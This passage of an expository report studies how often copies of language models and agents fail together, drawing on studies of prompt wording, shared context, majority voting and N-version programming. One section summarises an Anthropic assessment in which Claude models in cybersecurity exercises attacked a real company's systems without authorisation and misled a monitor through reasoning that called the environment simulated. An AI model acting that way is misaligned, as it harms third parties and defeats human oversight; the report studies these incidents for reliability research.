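Changes in wording can go beyond paraphrasing a question. Romanou and colleagues also added typos, split words, and put stray quotation marks and line breaks around prompts. Such changes accounted for about half of the variance in outcomes for most of the open-weight (downloadable) models they tested, and for more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The remaining variance comes from differences between questions, and its share of the total equals the correlation between the outcomes of two copies that get different versions of the same question. That correlation is about 0.5 for most of the open-weight models and at most about 0.75 for the two commercial ones.

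Some of these changes lower the correlation by damaging the prompt. On six multiple-choice tests, the worst typo or spacing change lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points, while the worst paraphrase lowered it by 0.4. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the drops were 9.3 and 5.7 points, respectively. Typos make copies fail on different questions partly by making them fail more often, much as a very high temperature does.

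Messing reports a far smaller role for wording than Romanou and colleagues do, even on MMLU, a test that both studies used. Romanou and colleagues attribute over half of the variance on MMLU to changes in the prompt, while Messing attributes 2.7% to them. The table below breaks down the variance for MMLU and AILuminate, two of the tests that Messing analysed. MMLU questions have an answer key, whereas AILuminate is a safety test in which other models judge whether a response is safe.

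| Source of variance in the average score | AILuminate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between items | 20.8% | 79.9% |
| Choice of judge (AILuminate) or tested model (MMLU) | 43.8% | 6.7% |
| Items that affect some judges or models more than others | 16.7% | 10.5% |
| Wording of the instructions, on its own | under 0.5% | 2.7% for all wording effects |
| Wording that affects some judges more than others | 12.4% | included above |

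On AILuminate, temperature made a negligible difference, and random variation between repeated runs contributed less than 0.5%.

The two studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Messing varied the instructions around the questions but not the questions themselves. The percentages also describe the variance of an average score, not of a single answer. The MMLU score averages 57,600 answers, from 200 questions, four sets of instructions, three models, three temperatures and eight repetitions. Averaging divides the variance between questions by 200 and the sampling variance by 57,600. Sampling could therefore add as much variance to a single answer as the choice of question does, yet account for almost none of the variance in this table.

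For copies given the same question, the most important effect is that one set of instructions may help on some questions and hurt on others. Averaging over 200 questions and four sets of instructions divides the variance from this effect by 800. Given the reported 2.7%, this variance could therefore be up to about 15% of the variance between questions in the same category. Rewording the instructions would then make copies fail only slightly more independently on MMLU.

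In the AILuminate column, the three terms that involve the judge add up to 73% of the variance. Copies of one model used as judges share its general strictness, so running the model again doesn't correct that strictness. Rewording the instructions can change the 12.4% that depends on the combination of wording and judge, but using a different model would change all three terms.

Whether the prompt or sampling explains more of the variation also depends on the outcome measured. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* compared ten prompts that asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle. The choice of prompt explained 36% of the variance in the originality of the ideas, and sampling explained 11%. For the number of ideas, the prompt explained 4% and sampling 34%. Some of the prompts went beyond rewording, for example by telling the model to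 take on a creative persona.

One bad set of instructions can have a larger effect than all these differences. Messing tried a fifth version of the prompt on MMLU that left out the request to answer with a letter, and many responses broke off before giving an answer. Messing excluded this version from the results above. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to wording from 2.7% to 70%. Copies that share such instructions tend to fail together, even on different questions.

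## What shared context does to the failures of agents

An agent's context is everything the model receives when it computes the next token, and the user's request is only a small part of it. The context usually begins with a system prompt and descriptions of the tools the agent can use. The request follows, sometimes with files or memory (notes from earlier sessions). Each step then adds the model's reasoning, the command it issued and whatever the tool returned, such as a web page, an error message or a screenshot. When the context gets too long, the surrounding software may replace older steps with a summary.

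Two copies given the same input start with identical contexts, but their contexts diverge once the copies act differently. How often the copies fail together therefore depends partly on how much of their later context they share.

### Three ways to arrange the copies

When several copies of an agent start from a context saved partway through a task, every copy receives any mistake in that context, whether it came from the user, a tool or the agent's own reasoning.

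The copies can also start from the same request and each gather their own context. A false statement in the request, or in a file they all read, still reaches every copy, but a badly chosen search affects only the copy that makes it.

The copies can also read and write a shared record, such as a notes file, a codebase or a message board. An error that one copy samples by chance and writes there can mislead every copy that reads the record later. Runs are then no longer independent even on a fixed input, because one copy's output becomes part of another's context.

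Suppose an agent has to fix a bug, and its first search finds the right file 80% of the time. The agent then fails 10% of the time if it has the right file and 90% of the time if it has the wrong one, so a single run fails 26% of the time. In the table, the saved context ends just after the first search. In the shared-record row, one copy writes down the file it found, and each of the others uses that file half of the time and otherwise does its own search.

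| Arrangement | One copy fails | Two copies both fail | Ten copies all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| All start from one saved context | 26% | 17.0% | 7.0% |
| Shared record | 26% | 11.9% | 0.13% |
| Each gathers its own context | 26% | 6.8% | 0.00014% |

These differences arise on a single task, so they come on top of any correlation due to some tasks being harder than others. To include both effects, let θ(x, h) be the probability of failure on input x after history h, the steps up to the point where someone saves the context. Let θ̄(x) be the average of θ(x, h) over the histories that can follow from x. The variance then splits as it did for questions and wordings:

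Var(Y) = Var(θ̄) + E[variance of θ between histories of one input] + E[θ(1 − θ)]

Copies started from one saved context share the first two terms, while copies that gather their own context share only the first. In the example, the second term is the gap of 10.2 percentage points between the top and bottom rows for two copies.

### How early choices change a run

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) studied where runs of the same task diverge. Six models each attempted 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender, ten times per task at a temperature of 1. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same command, so the differences between runs came from the models. In 60% of cases where two runs diverged, they did so within the first two steps. But even the hard tasks averaged only three tool calls, which left little room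 for late divergence.

Yagubyan also compared combinations of task and model. In those where runs used similar sequences of tools, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% in those where the sequences varied more. Differences in what the agent passed to a tool, such as the phrasing of a search, weren't clearly related to success. An ambiguous task could cause both varied tool choices and failures, so this comparison doesn't show that an unusual first step makes a run fail.

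Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, studied agents that operate ordinary desktop software. One agent based on GPT-5 solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten, so its results were mixed on about 42% of tasks. In a comparison with three runs per task, it succeeded in 57.6% of runs and solved 45.4% of tasks in all three. If its runs had been independent overall, it would have solved 19% in all three. These figures imply an ICC between 0.50 and 0.75, compared with 0.71 to 0.82 for the coding agents discussed earlier.

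The researchers then removed the random draws from three smaller models by using greedy decoding and arithmetic that doesn't depend on batch size. Results were still mixed on at least 12% to 19% of tasks, depending on the model. Under this setup, identical contexts produce identical output, so the agents probably received slightly different screenshots, for instance because a window loaded a moment later.

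Removing the random draws raised the share of tasks solved in all three runs from 12.5% to 18.0% for one model and from 15.2% to 20.5% for another, but lowered it from 22.2% to 16.6% for the third. Also giving every run the same written plan brought the shares to 18.8%, 16.9% and 21.9%, respectively. A shared plan makes the runs more alike, but it also passes its mistakes on to all of them.

### Information that arrives in pieces

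A user who reveals a task gradually also changes what is in the model's context when it first attempts an answer. Laban and Hayashi (2025) tested this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* with 15 models and 600 instructions for six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and arithmetic. They split each instruction into short pieces. For example, one arithmetic problem became a question about when Jay would be ready for a snowball fight, followed by separate messages about how many snowballs he makes, how many he needs and how fast they melt.

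Each model attempted each instruction ten times in each of three forms: the original, the original split into pieces but sent in one message, and the pieces spread over a conversation with a simulated user. When the pieces came in one message, models scored on average 95.1% of what they scored with the original. When the pieces came over several turns, the average score was 39% lower than with the original.

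Laban and Hayashi divided this drop into two parts. Aptitude, the 90th-percentile score over the ten runs of an instruction, fell by an average of 16%. Unreliability, the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles, rose by 112%. On tasks scored only as right or wrong, unreliability is roughly the share of instructions on which some runs succeed and others fail. So spreading out the information made the models fail more often, but much of the increase came on tasks they could still sometimes solve.

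Lowering the temperature helped much less in conversations than with single messages. The table gives the unreliability of two models, in percentage points.

| How the task arrives | GPT-4o-mini, T = 1 | GPT-4o-mini, T = 0 | GPT-4o, T = 1 | GPT-4o, T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 16.0 | 6.8 | 17.8 | 2.8 |
| All pieces in one message | 20.2 | 9.5 | 20.2 | 5.8 |
| Conversation, simulated user at T = 1 | 49.8 | 51.0 | 41.0 | 31.8 |
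| Conversation, simulated user at T = 0 | 38.5 | 30.5 | 35.8 | 29.7 |

Part of the unreliability in conversations comes from the simulated user, another language model that chose which piece to reveal next and reworded it, so copies received different messages. But about 30 points of unreliability remained even with both models at temperature zero. Laban and Hayashi attribute this to small differences in early turns that grow as each reply becomes context for the next.

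They also found that models often attempted a full answer too early, filled the gaps with assumptions and then kept relying on that answer after the user had supplied the missing facts. In another experiment that supports this explanation, the simulated user repeated all the pieces of information in one message at the end of the conversation. This raised GPT-4o's average score on four of the tasks from 59.1% to 76.6%. It scored 90.9% when it received the same pieces in one message without the earlier conversation, so the old turns still lowered its score after it had all the information.

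Laban and Hayashi therefore advise users to put everything into one message and to start a new conversation when one goes wrong. Srinivasan and colleagues found that coding agents should continue rather than restart, but that finding concerned attempts that had not yet failed. A user who starts a new conversation already knows that the old one has failed and can also give the new copy a better input.

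### Information that the agent looks up

Taking more steps can also give an agent evidence that a single prompt lacks. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models 90 recorded faults in cloud software and asked which component had caused each one. In the one-shot setup, fixed rules selected measurements and log entries, and the model answered in a single call. Two agents could instead investigate for themselves, one by querying the data and the other, OpenAI's Codex, by writing analysis code.

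The researchers ran each setup three times on each case with GPT-6 Luna. The one-shot setup failed all three times on 26% of cases, and the two agents did so on 14% to 16%. The setups had mixed results on similar shares of cases, about 30% for one-shot and 32% to 36% for the agents. Looking things up mainly reduced the number of cases on which every run failed, whereas the conversations in Laban and Hayashi's study mainly made results less consistent.

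The two studies differ in what the extra steps added. Laban and Hayashi's conversations contained no information beyond the original instruction, but gave the model more chances to go wrong. In the study by Bi and colleagues, an agent could find evidence that the fixed package had left out. Every one-shot run of a case received the same package, so all of those runs lacked the same evidence.

Their figures imply an ICC of roughly 0.6 for one-shot answers and 0.5 for the agents. One would expect a lower ICC for the agents if gathering their own evidence makes copies' failures less correlated, but with 90 cases and three runs, the difference could be due to chance. The agents also had more opportunity to compute and check, so their better results aren't due only to having separate contexts.

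With a stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the agents had mixed results on only 7% to 8% of cases, and the implied ICC rose to about 0.8. They failed less often, but when one run failed, the others were more likely to fail too.

In one case, a service had stopped accepting connections, and the clearest clue was an error message in another service's log. The one-shot package included that message, and all three runs found the cause. The agent FoA, which is programmed to follow one of several fixed procedures, blamed the wrong service because its procedure had no step for reading logs. Any other copy following that procedure would have missed the message too.

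### Changing an agent's surroundings

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also compared three runs on the normal desktop with one run on the normal desktop and two on cosmetically altered versions. With the altered versions included, the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in all three runs fell from 61.2% to 55.7%, while its average success rate fell only from 70.2% to 67.5%. GPT-5's share of tasks solved every time fell from 45.4% to 41.6%, which wasn't statistically significant, and Kimi 2.5's barely changed. As with paraphrases, changing the surroundings can make runs succeed together less often even when it has little effect on the average.

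Vague instructions, which left each copy to guess what the user wanted, had a larger effect. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to spell out what counted as success, GPT-5 solved 57.6% of them in all three runs instead of 45.4%, and Claude solved 67.3% instead of 61.2%. But the rewrites drew on the scoring program, so they may have added requirements that even a careful reader couldn't have inferred from the original instructions.

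In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 165 GAIA questions and 26 customer-service tasks. They ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it. They also paraphrased the instructions, made tools return errors and changed the format of the data. Most models handled the errors and format changes well, but some models were much more sensitive to paraphrases than others.

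These tests compare average accuracy before and after each change. If a new data format made an agent fail ten tasks it used to solve and solve ten it used to fail, its average accuracy would stay the same and the tests would show no effect. Giving copies different formats would still reduce joint failures in that case.

Rabanser and colleagues separately measured agreement between repeated runs and found it modest for every model. Their score is the average of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed, so an agent that fails every run of every task gets a perfect score. Smaller models often scored as well as or better than larger ones. The researchers attribute this to larger models having more ways to approach a task, but smaller models may also have gained points by failing the same tasks every time.

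When Gupta combined several changes to the instructions, including paraphrases, irrelevant details and corrections partway through, the success rate of agents using Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 96.9% to 88.1%. Failures rose from 5 to 19 out of 160 runs. Gupta tested each level of change on only 20 tasks, with eight runs per task, so the 19 failures could have come from as few as three tasks. Each exact setup was run only twice, too few times to estimate a correlation.

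Gupta's software also made tools fail, with a separate random draw for each call. This makes copies fail more often but doesn't make them fail together. In a real outage, every copy that needs the service gets an error at the same time, so tests with independent errors can make a group of copies look safer than it is.

### Copies that read one another's output

The cleanest evidence on shared records comes from the simulated surveys in *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data* (Robinson, 2026), where language models answered questions for people with given demographic profiles. When a model wrote answers for ten people in one response, each person's answers became context for the next. Robinson compared the correlations between answers, such as those about trust and income, with those among real respondents. Writing ten people at a time instead of one increased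 the average error in the correlations by 48% to 58% for a Qwen model and by 114% to 127% for a Llama model.

To test whether the earlier answers caused this, Robinson gave the models nine completed health records and asked for a tenth. The nine always contained the same values for body mass index and time spent sitting, but Robinson varied which values went together. For the Qwen model, the correlation in the tenth records averaged 0.96 when people with a higher index sat more in the first nine, and −0.67 when they sat less. A chance pattern in the first few records can therefore carry over to later ones.

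In a separate test, hiding the earlier answers reduced the error in the correlations but made the spread of answers to individual questions less realistic, so the shared context had also helped. Robinson measured survey answers within one response, not the failures of separate agents, but a separate copy that read the same nine records could be influenced in the same way.

### One false premise in several runs

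In 2026, the prompts for several runs of Claude models wrongly stated that the model had no internet access. The runs were cybersecurity exercises, built for Anthropic by an outside company, in which a model had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional organisation's computers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes seven runs in which models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Each model worked alone, so the false statement came from its instructions and not from other runs.

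In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attempted the same exercise, and each time it attacked the same real company, whose name was nearly identical to that of the exercise's fictional company. The model also found user accounts there that Anthropic suspects other AI instances had created. If so, those instances had unintentionally left a record in the company's live system that other instances could read.

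The false premise doesn't fully explain what happened. Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model described the internet as a simulation in their reasoning, but Opus 4.7 described the company as real and assumed it was part of the exercise. Anthropic also blames the models' biased reading of evidence and their willingness to cause harm to complete a task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another incident, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after UK AISI had deliberately given it internet access.

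Anthropic replayed parts of the transcripts many times, which amounts to starting copies from one saved context. In the original run, the research model recognised a real company's name and stopped. The table shows how often it stopped within ten actions when Anthropic replayed that moment, sometimes after changing the context.

| Change to the saved context | Replays that stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
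| Company made to look fictional | 0% |
| Neutral sentence added to the model's reasoning | 14% |
| Added sentence calling the environment simulated | 0% |
| Added sentence calling the environment real | 100% |

The original decision to stop was therefore lucky. Two copies started from the unchanged context would both continue about 89% of the time. With either of the last two sentences added, the context fully determined the outcome.

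A 5.5% chance of stopping within ten actions doesn't determine how likely the model is to stop over a longer run. If each stretch of ten actions were independent, the model would stop within 200 actions about 68% of the time. If whatever kept it going in one stretch also kept it going in the next, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

The model's own recent actions also affected whether it stopped. Anthropic inserted a reminder of the permitted targets into Mythos 5's transcript shortly before harmful actions. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in the context, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder.

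The history also affected how the model described new evidence. When separate copies of Mythos 5 received each tool result on its own, they judged 79% to come from real systems. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly treated the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. Part of this gap arises because Anthropic asked the separate copies directly whether the results were real, but did not ask the original model.

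Another model can adopt the error by reading the transcript. Anthropic tested a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.8 on the Mythos 5 transcript, and it flagged about 1% of the actions. When Anthropic removed Mythos 5's reasoning, which repeatedly described the environment as simulated, the monitor flagged about 50%.

Anthropic then built simulated versions of the exercises. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action 82% of the time, Mythos 5.1 33% and Opus 5 31%. These rates may not reflect real use, because an automated tester tried to provoke harmful behaviour and the models were right when they called the setting simulated. The rates also don't determine how often copies fail together. Two copies of Opus 5 in the same scenario would both take such an action 9.6% of the time if they failed independently, but 31% of the time if the scenario alone determined the outcome.

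The original incidents can't narrow that range because they are all failures. Estimating a correlation would require results from every run of several exercises, including the harmless runs. Four attacks on the same company would imply near-certain failure if Opus 4.7 had attempted that exercise four times, but a 4% failure rate if it had attempted it a hundred times.

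## Tests of voting and redundancy among copies

Voting among copies is a practical test of independence. If copies failed independently and each failed less than half the time, a vote among enough of them would almost never be wrong. In practice, voting removes far fewer errors than this, unless the task consists of steps that the model nearly always gets right.

### What a majority vote can remove

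Suppose a question has only two possible answers, so all copies that fail give the same wrong answer. On an input with failure probability θ, a vote among three copies is wrong if at least two of them fail, which has probability

3θ²(1 − θ) + θ³ = 3θ² − 2θ³

This is smaller than θ when θ is below one half and larger when θ is above one half. Voting therefore helps on inputs that copies usually get right and does harm on inputs they usually get wrong. More copies strengthen both effects. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, proves where this leads for voters that share a cause of error. Leaving aside inputs where θ is exactly one half, as the number of copies grows,

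P(majority wrong) → P(θ > ½)

An endless supply of copies would thus still get every input with θ above one half wrong. For the earlier beta-binomial example, with μ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.75, voting achieves very little:

| Copies voting | Vote is wrong if copies failed independently | Vote is wrong on the same input, ρ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 9.7% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 9.7% |
| Ever more | 0% | 9.5% |

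Even these figures depend on the beta curve. The two other models from the earlier comparison have the same μ and ρ, but voting makes one of them worse:

| How difficulty varies | Three copies vote | Very many copies vote |
|---|---|---|
| 12.9% of inputs fail 77.5% of the time, the rest never | 11.2% | 12.9% |
| Beta distribution | 9.7% | 9.5% |
| 7.7% of inputs always fail, the rest fail 2.5% of the time | 7.9% | 7.7% |

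The model in the top row eventually solves almost every problem if it is allowed to retry. A user should run many copies of it if they can recognise a right answer, but just one if they can only count votes.

### The effective number of votes

A common way to express the cost of correlation is the effective number of votes. For n copies on the same input, the share that fail has variance

(μ(1 − μ)/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

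With independent copies, the second factor would be 1. The n copies therefore have the same variance as a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number of votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The effective number of independent votes can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the copies' errors. At ρ = 0.75, three copies are equivalent to 1.2 independent votes and ten to 1.3, and the limit is 1.33 however many copies are added.

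The formula measures how steady the vote share is, not how often the majority is right. Suppose a model never fails on half of its inputs and fails 40% of the time on the other half. Then μ is 0.2 and ρ is 0.25, so the vote share is never steadier than that of four independent votes, however many copies vote. Five independent copies with a 20% failure rate would produce a wrong majority 5.8% of the time. A vote among 101 copies of this model is wrong only about 1% of the time, because no input has a θ above one half. Aksu draws the same distinction, noting that a shared cause that never pushes the voters below chance slows a vote's convergence on the right answer but doesn't prevent it.

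On questions with many possible answers, a vote can succeed even when θ is above one half if the failures are spread over different answers, as in the earlier example with six wrong answers.

### Programs written by different people and different models

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment on N-version programming, which used 27 programs written by students at two universities. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. All 27 first had to pass 200 test cases, and in a million further cases, 23 of them were right more than 99.9% of the time.

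At least two programs failed on 1,255 of the test cases. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure counts imply that this would have happened on about 126. On two test cases, eight programs failed. The programmers came from two universities, but that didn't prevent joint failures, since the shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined all occurred in programs from both.

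One such fault concerned three points on a straight line. Seen from one point, the other two may lie in the same direction or in opposite directions, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. The mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson concluded that redundancy may improve reliability less than the theory of independent failures predicts, and that a system might need more versions to reach a given reliability.

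Ron and colleagues, who repeated the experiment with coding agents, also tested voting. They formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from their 48 programs and let each group vote on the same million inputs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs.

That is a useful gain, but much smaller than the gain expected under independence. If the programs had failed independently, the 115 expected joint failures would have been spread over 1,128 pairs of programs, or about 0.1 per pair. A group of three contains three pairs, so the average group would have failed about 0.3 times in a million. The real groups failed more than 400 times as often.

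Most of the improvement also came from outvoting one bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, the single programs would have averaged 173 failures, not far above the groups' average of 131. The median was zero both with and without voting. Nearly all the failures that remained after voting occurred on the same 419 inputs. The published counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on all of these inputs, so any group with at least two of the 18 failed on them too. The agents' most common mistake was geometric. The specification called for the smallest circle containing three points, but many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

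Ron and colleagues generated only one program from each combination of model, agent system and programming language. Their results therefore measure how much voting helps when the voters differ by design. Copies of a single model differ only through random sampling, so voting among them would probably help less.

### Programs written by one model

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 224 programming-contest problems. Each model wrote five solutions per problem in each of five programming languages and under each of three prompting strategies, at a temperature of 0.6. The researchers discarded the 41% of solutions that failed three basic tests. They then had groups of three or five solutions vote on each problem's remaining tests, and counted a group as successful only if its majority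 was right on all of them.

The average solution succeeded 88% of the time, groups of three 90% and groups of five 91%. To judge these gains, Nogueira and colleagues calculated how often each group would have succeeded if its members had failed the same number of tests each, but on unrelated tests. They report the gain from voting as a fraction of the gain under that assumption:

| What the members of a group have in common | Groups of three | Groups of five |
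|---|---|---|
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| At least two models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same programming language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| At least two languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same prompting strategy | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| At least two prompting strategies | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Groups of solutions from one model achieved about a quarter of the gain that independent solutions would have, and using five solutions instead of three didn't increase that fraction. By this measure, all 12 models did better when their solutions were grouped with other models' solutions rather than with more of their own. Changing the prompting strategy made little difference, even though one of the three strategies asked for unconventional solutions.

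The same-model figure may overstate how independently copies fail, because a same-model group could mix languages and prompting strategies, whereas copies given one input share both. The calculation also takes each solution's number of failures as given. If a problem is so hard that every solution fails most of its tests, the vote would fail even if the failures were independent, so that problem hardly counts against voting. The fractions therefore measure only the tendency to fail the same tests within a problem and leave out the tendency to fail the same problems.

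The calculation's assumption that all tests of a problem are equally likely to expose a fault works in the other direction. Some tests are harder than others, and part of the shortfall comes from those. This is not a flaw when estimating how much voting helps in practice, because uneven difficulty is what makes failures coincide in Eckhardt and Lee's theory.

In absolute terms, the same-model groups succeeded more often than the mixed ones, 94% against 91% for groups of five. Nogueira and colleagues attribute this to their initial filter, which left more solutions from strong models, so those models supplied more of the same-model groups. No combination of models beat GPT-OSS alone, which succeeded 98% of the time. The strongest pairing, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, reached 97%.

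### Giving the voters different strategies

Telling each copy of one model to approach the problem differently is a simpler way to vary the voters than using different models. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, tried this in a competition in which AI systems solve 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems. The model, gpt-oss-120b, attempted each problem up to eight times at a temperature of 1, and the answer was chosen by a vote that gave somewhat more weight to confident attempts. When all eight copies had the same instructions, 21 entries solved an average of 39.3 problems, with a standard deviation of 1.7.

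Nitarach then told some copies to use other strategies, such as starting with small cases, working backwards from the constraints, or identifying the type of problem first. Two mixtures in which the original instructions kept the largest share scored 40 each, and an even mixture of all four strategies scored 38. These scores make a large benefit from diversity unlikely, but with one entry per mixture and a standard deviation of 1.7, they can't support Nitarach's conclusion that diversity made things worse.

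Mixing strategies within a group does not always improve its vote. On a two-way choice, a large group split evenly between two strategies gets an input right if the average of the two failure probabilities is below one half. Suppose the original instructions fail 60% of the time on one problem and the alternative fails 30%. The average is 45%, so the mixed group gets the problem right. On another problem, the failure rates might be 40% and 70%. The average is then 55%, so the mixed group gets wrong a problem that a group using only the original instructions would have got right. When all eight copies used the same alternative strategy, they scored between 36 and 39, so on balance the alternatives were probably somewhat weaker. Rewording a prompt can raise the chance that at least one copy succeeds, but a vote succeeds only if the right answer is the most common one.

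Nitarach offers another explanation, that random sampling had already removed the correlation. All 19 estimates of the correlation between attempts at a problem were negative, but they are not evidence that copies fail independently. The formula compares the attempts at one problem with their own average, so for N attempts it gives −1/(N − 1) whatever the results are. Eight attempts always yield −0.143, and three always yield −0.5. The estimates also leave out every problem on which all attempts succeeded or all failed, and those problems contribute the most to the correlation between copies.

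### Choosing an answer without counting votes

The competition's organisers found that gpt-oss-120b solved about 45.5 of the 50 problems at least once when given 20 attempts at each. Nitarach's votes averaged 39.3 correct answers and never exceeded 42. The organisers allowed more attempts, which accounts for some of the difference, but Nitarach attributes the gap to right answers that were outvoted by a more common wrong one.

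Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, tested a system that finds where several agents' reasoning diverges and has another model judge which branch has better support. When the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right, the system picked the right answer 65% of the time on GSM8K word problems and 82% on AMC competition problems. Majority voting always fails in these cases. Over all questions, the system beat majority voting by an average of about 3 percentage points. The models were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

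Aksu's analysis explains why a check can succeed where a vote can't. If a check accepts right answers with probability β and wrong ones with probability α, acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by β/α. If copies fail 90% of the time on an input, the odds of a right answer are 1 to 9, and voting would make a right answer less likely. A check that accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones raises the odds to 4 to 9, or a 31% chance, and a second check of the same quality raises the chance to 64%.

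The second step requires the two checks to make unrelated mistakes. A test suite and a mathematical proof checker might do so, but two copies of one model reading the same faulty argument may well make related mistakes, in which case the second check adds little.

### Copies that nearly always agree

In some uses, copies agree so often that voting rarely changes the answer. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, 2026) gave models the profiles of real respondents to American election surveys, including their age, education and ideology, and asked how each person had voted in the presidential election. They used surveys from 2012, 2016 and 2020, with between 1,978 and 5,141 respondents each, and ran every profile five times at a temperature of 0.7.

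Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same vote in all five runs for 99.3% to 99.6% of respondents. It was right about 82% to 85% of the time, so the intraclass correlation of its errors must have been at least 0.98. At that correlation, any number of copies is equivalent to barely more than one independent vote. Llama 3.1 8B gave the same vote in all five runs for 84% to 90% of respondents, which implies a correlation between about 0.6 and 0.9.

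Two people with identical profiles can vote differently, so even a perfect forecaster would misjudge some of them, and the same ones every time. Runs that agree on a wrong answer are therefore not necessarily at fault. For this reason, Qi and colleagues also compared each group's predicted vote with its actual vote, where these individual errors should roughly cancel. Claude put the Democratic share among men 8.5 to 10.6 percentage points too low in all three elections. For racial and ethnic groups, the largest error from a majority vote of five runs was statistically indistinguishable from that of a single run, for both models and in every election.

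Unlike repetition, changing the input affected Claude's errors. When Qi and colleagues left gender out of the 2020 profiles, Claude's largest error for a gender group fell by 42%, and its accuracy for individuals stayed about the same. But the effect of removing information was hard to predict, since leaving out race increased the average error for racial groups by over 40%.

The set-up also favours agreement, because the model only had to name one of two candidates in a very short answer.

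### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports the best result for voting among copies. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and the researchers allowed no mistakes. A model that gets one move in a thousand wrong has practically no chance of finishing on its own.

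Meyerson and colleagues split the task into single moves. For each one, GPT-4.1-mini received the current position, the previous move and a correct general strategy, but none of the earlier conversation. The system kept sampling answers until one of them was k votes ahead of every other. If only one wrong answer competes with the right one, the probability that the vote settles on the wrong answer is

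1 / (1 + ((1 − θ)/θ)ᵏ)

With a lead of three votes, the system made every move correctly. The formula shows how strongly this result depends on θ. The last column gives the lead needed to finish the whole task with at least 95% probability if every move had the same θ.

| θ for one move | Vote is wrong with a lead of 3 | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in a billion | 3 |
| 10% | 0.14% | 8 |
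| 40% | 23% | 42 |
| 60% | 77% | None is enough |

Voting suits this task because each step is tiny and the instructions specify what to do, so θ is far below one half on nearly every step. At such values, a few extra votes make errors very rare. The system needs the right move to be the most common answer on every step, but the steps need not be equally hard, as overall independence would require. Splitting a task helps because it replaces one input on which θ is close to 1 with a million inputs on which θ is close to 0.

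If θ were 60% on just one of the million moves, the whole attempt would still fail about 77% of the time. Meyerson and colleagues therefore looked for steps on which errors coincide. In a preliminary test, they ran 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice, and no step failed both times. This is weaker evidence of independence than it seems, because a modest correlation could easily go undetected. With a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and a correlation of 0.1, joint failures would be about 100 times as common as under independence, but the test would still have a 36% chance of finding none.

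The full run was large enough to reveal the correlation. If all steps had been equally hard, the first two answers would both have been wrong on one or two steps at most. The number was much higher when the researchers counted very long answers and repaired misformatted ones. A few steps had unusually high error rates for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of sampling before an answer won.

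Before counting the votes, the system discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format and sampled again. The error rate rose from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10 once an answer exceeded roughly 700 tokens, often because the model's reasoning had become confused and repetitive. Answers in the wrong format tended to come from similarly confused reasoning. Discarding both kinds barely changed the average error rate, since such answers were rare, but it reduced the number of steps on which the first two answers were both wrong.

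Discarding works only if some copies avoid the confusion. It can't help on a step where the model gives a short, well-formed wrong answer every time. The system sampled its first answer at temperature zero and the rest at 0.1, so the copies had little chance of departing from the model's most probable move. The system's success implies that this move was right on practically all of the million steps. For tasks with steps where the most probable move is wrong, Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between samples, which changes θ.

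The result also depended heavily on the strategy in the prompt. Meyerson and colleagues wanted to test whether a model can carry out a plan reliably, so they supplied a plan known to be correct. If the plan had contained an error, every copy would have received it, and the majority vote would have reproduced it.

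## What repeated trials can show about reliability

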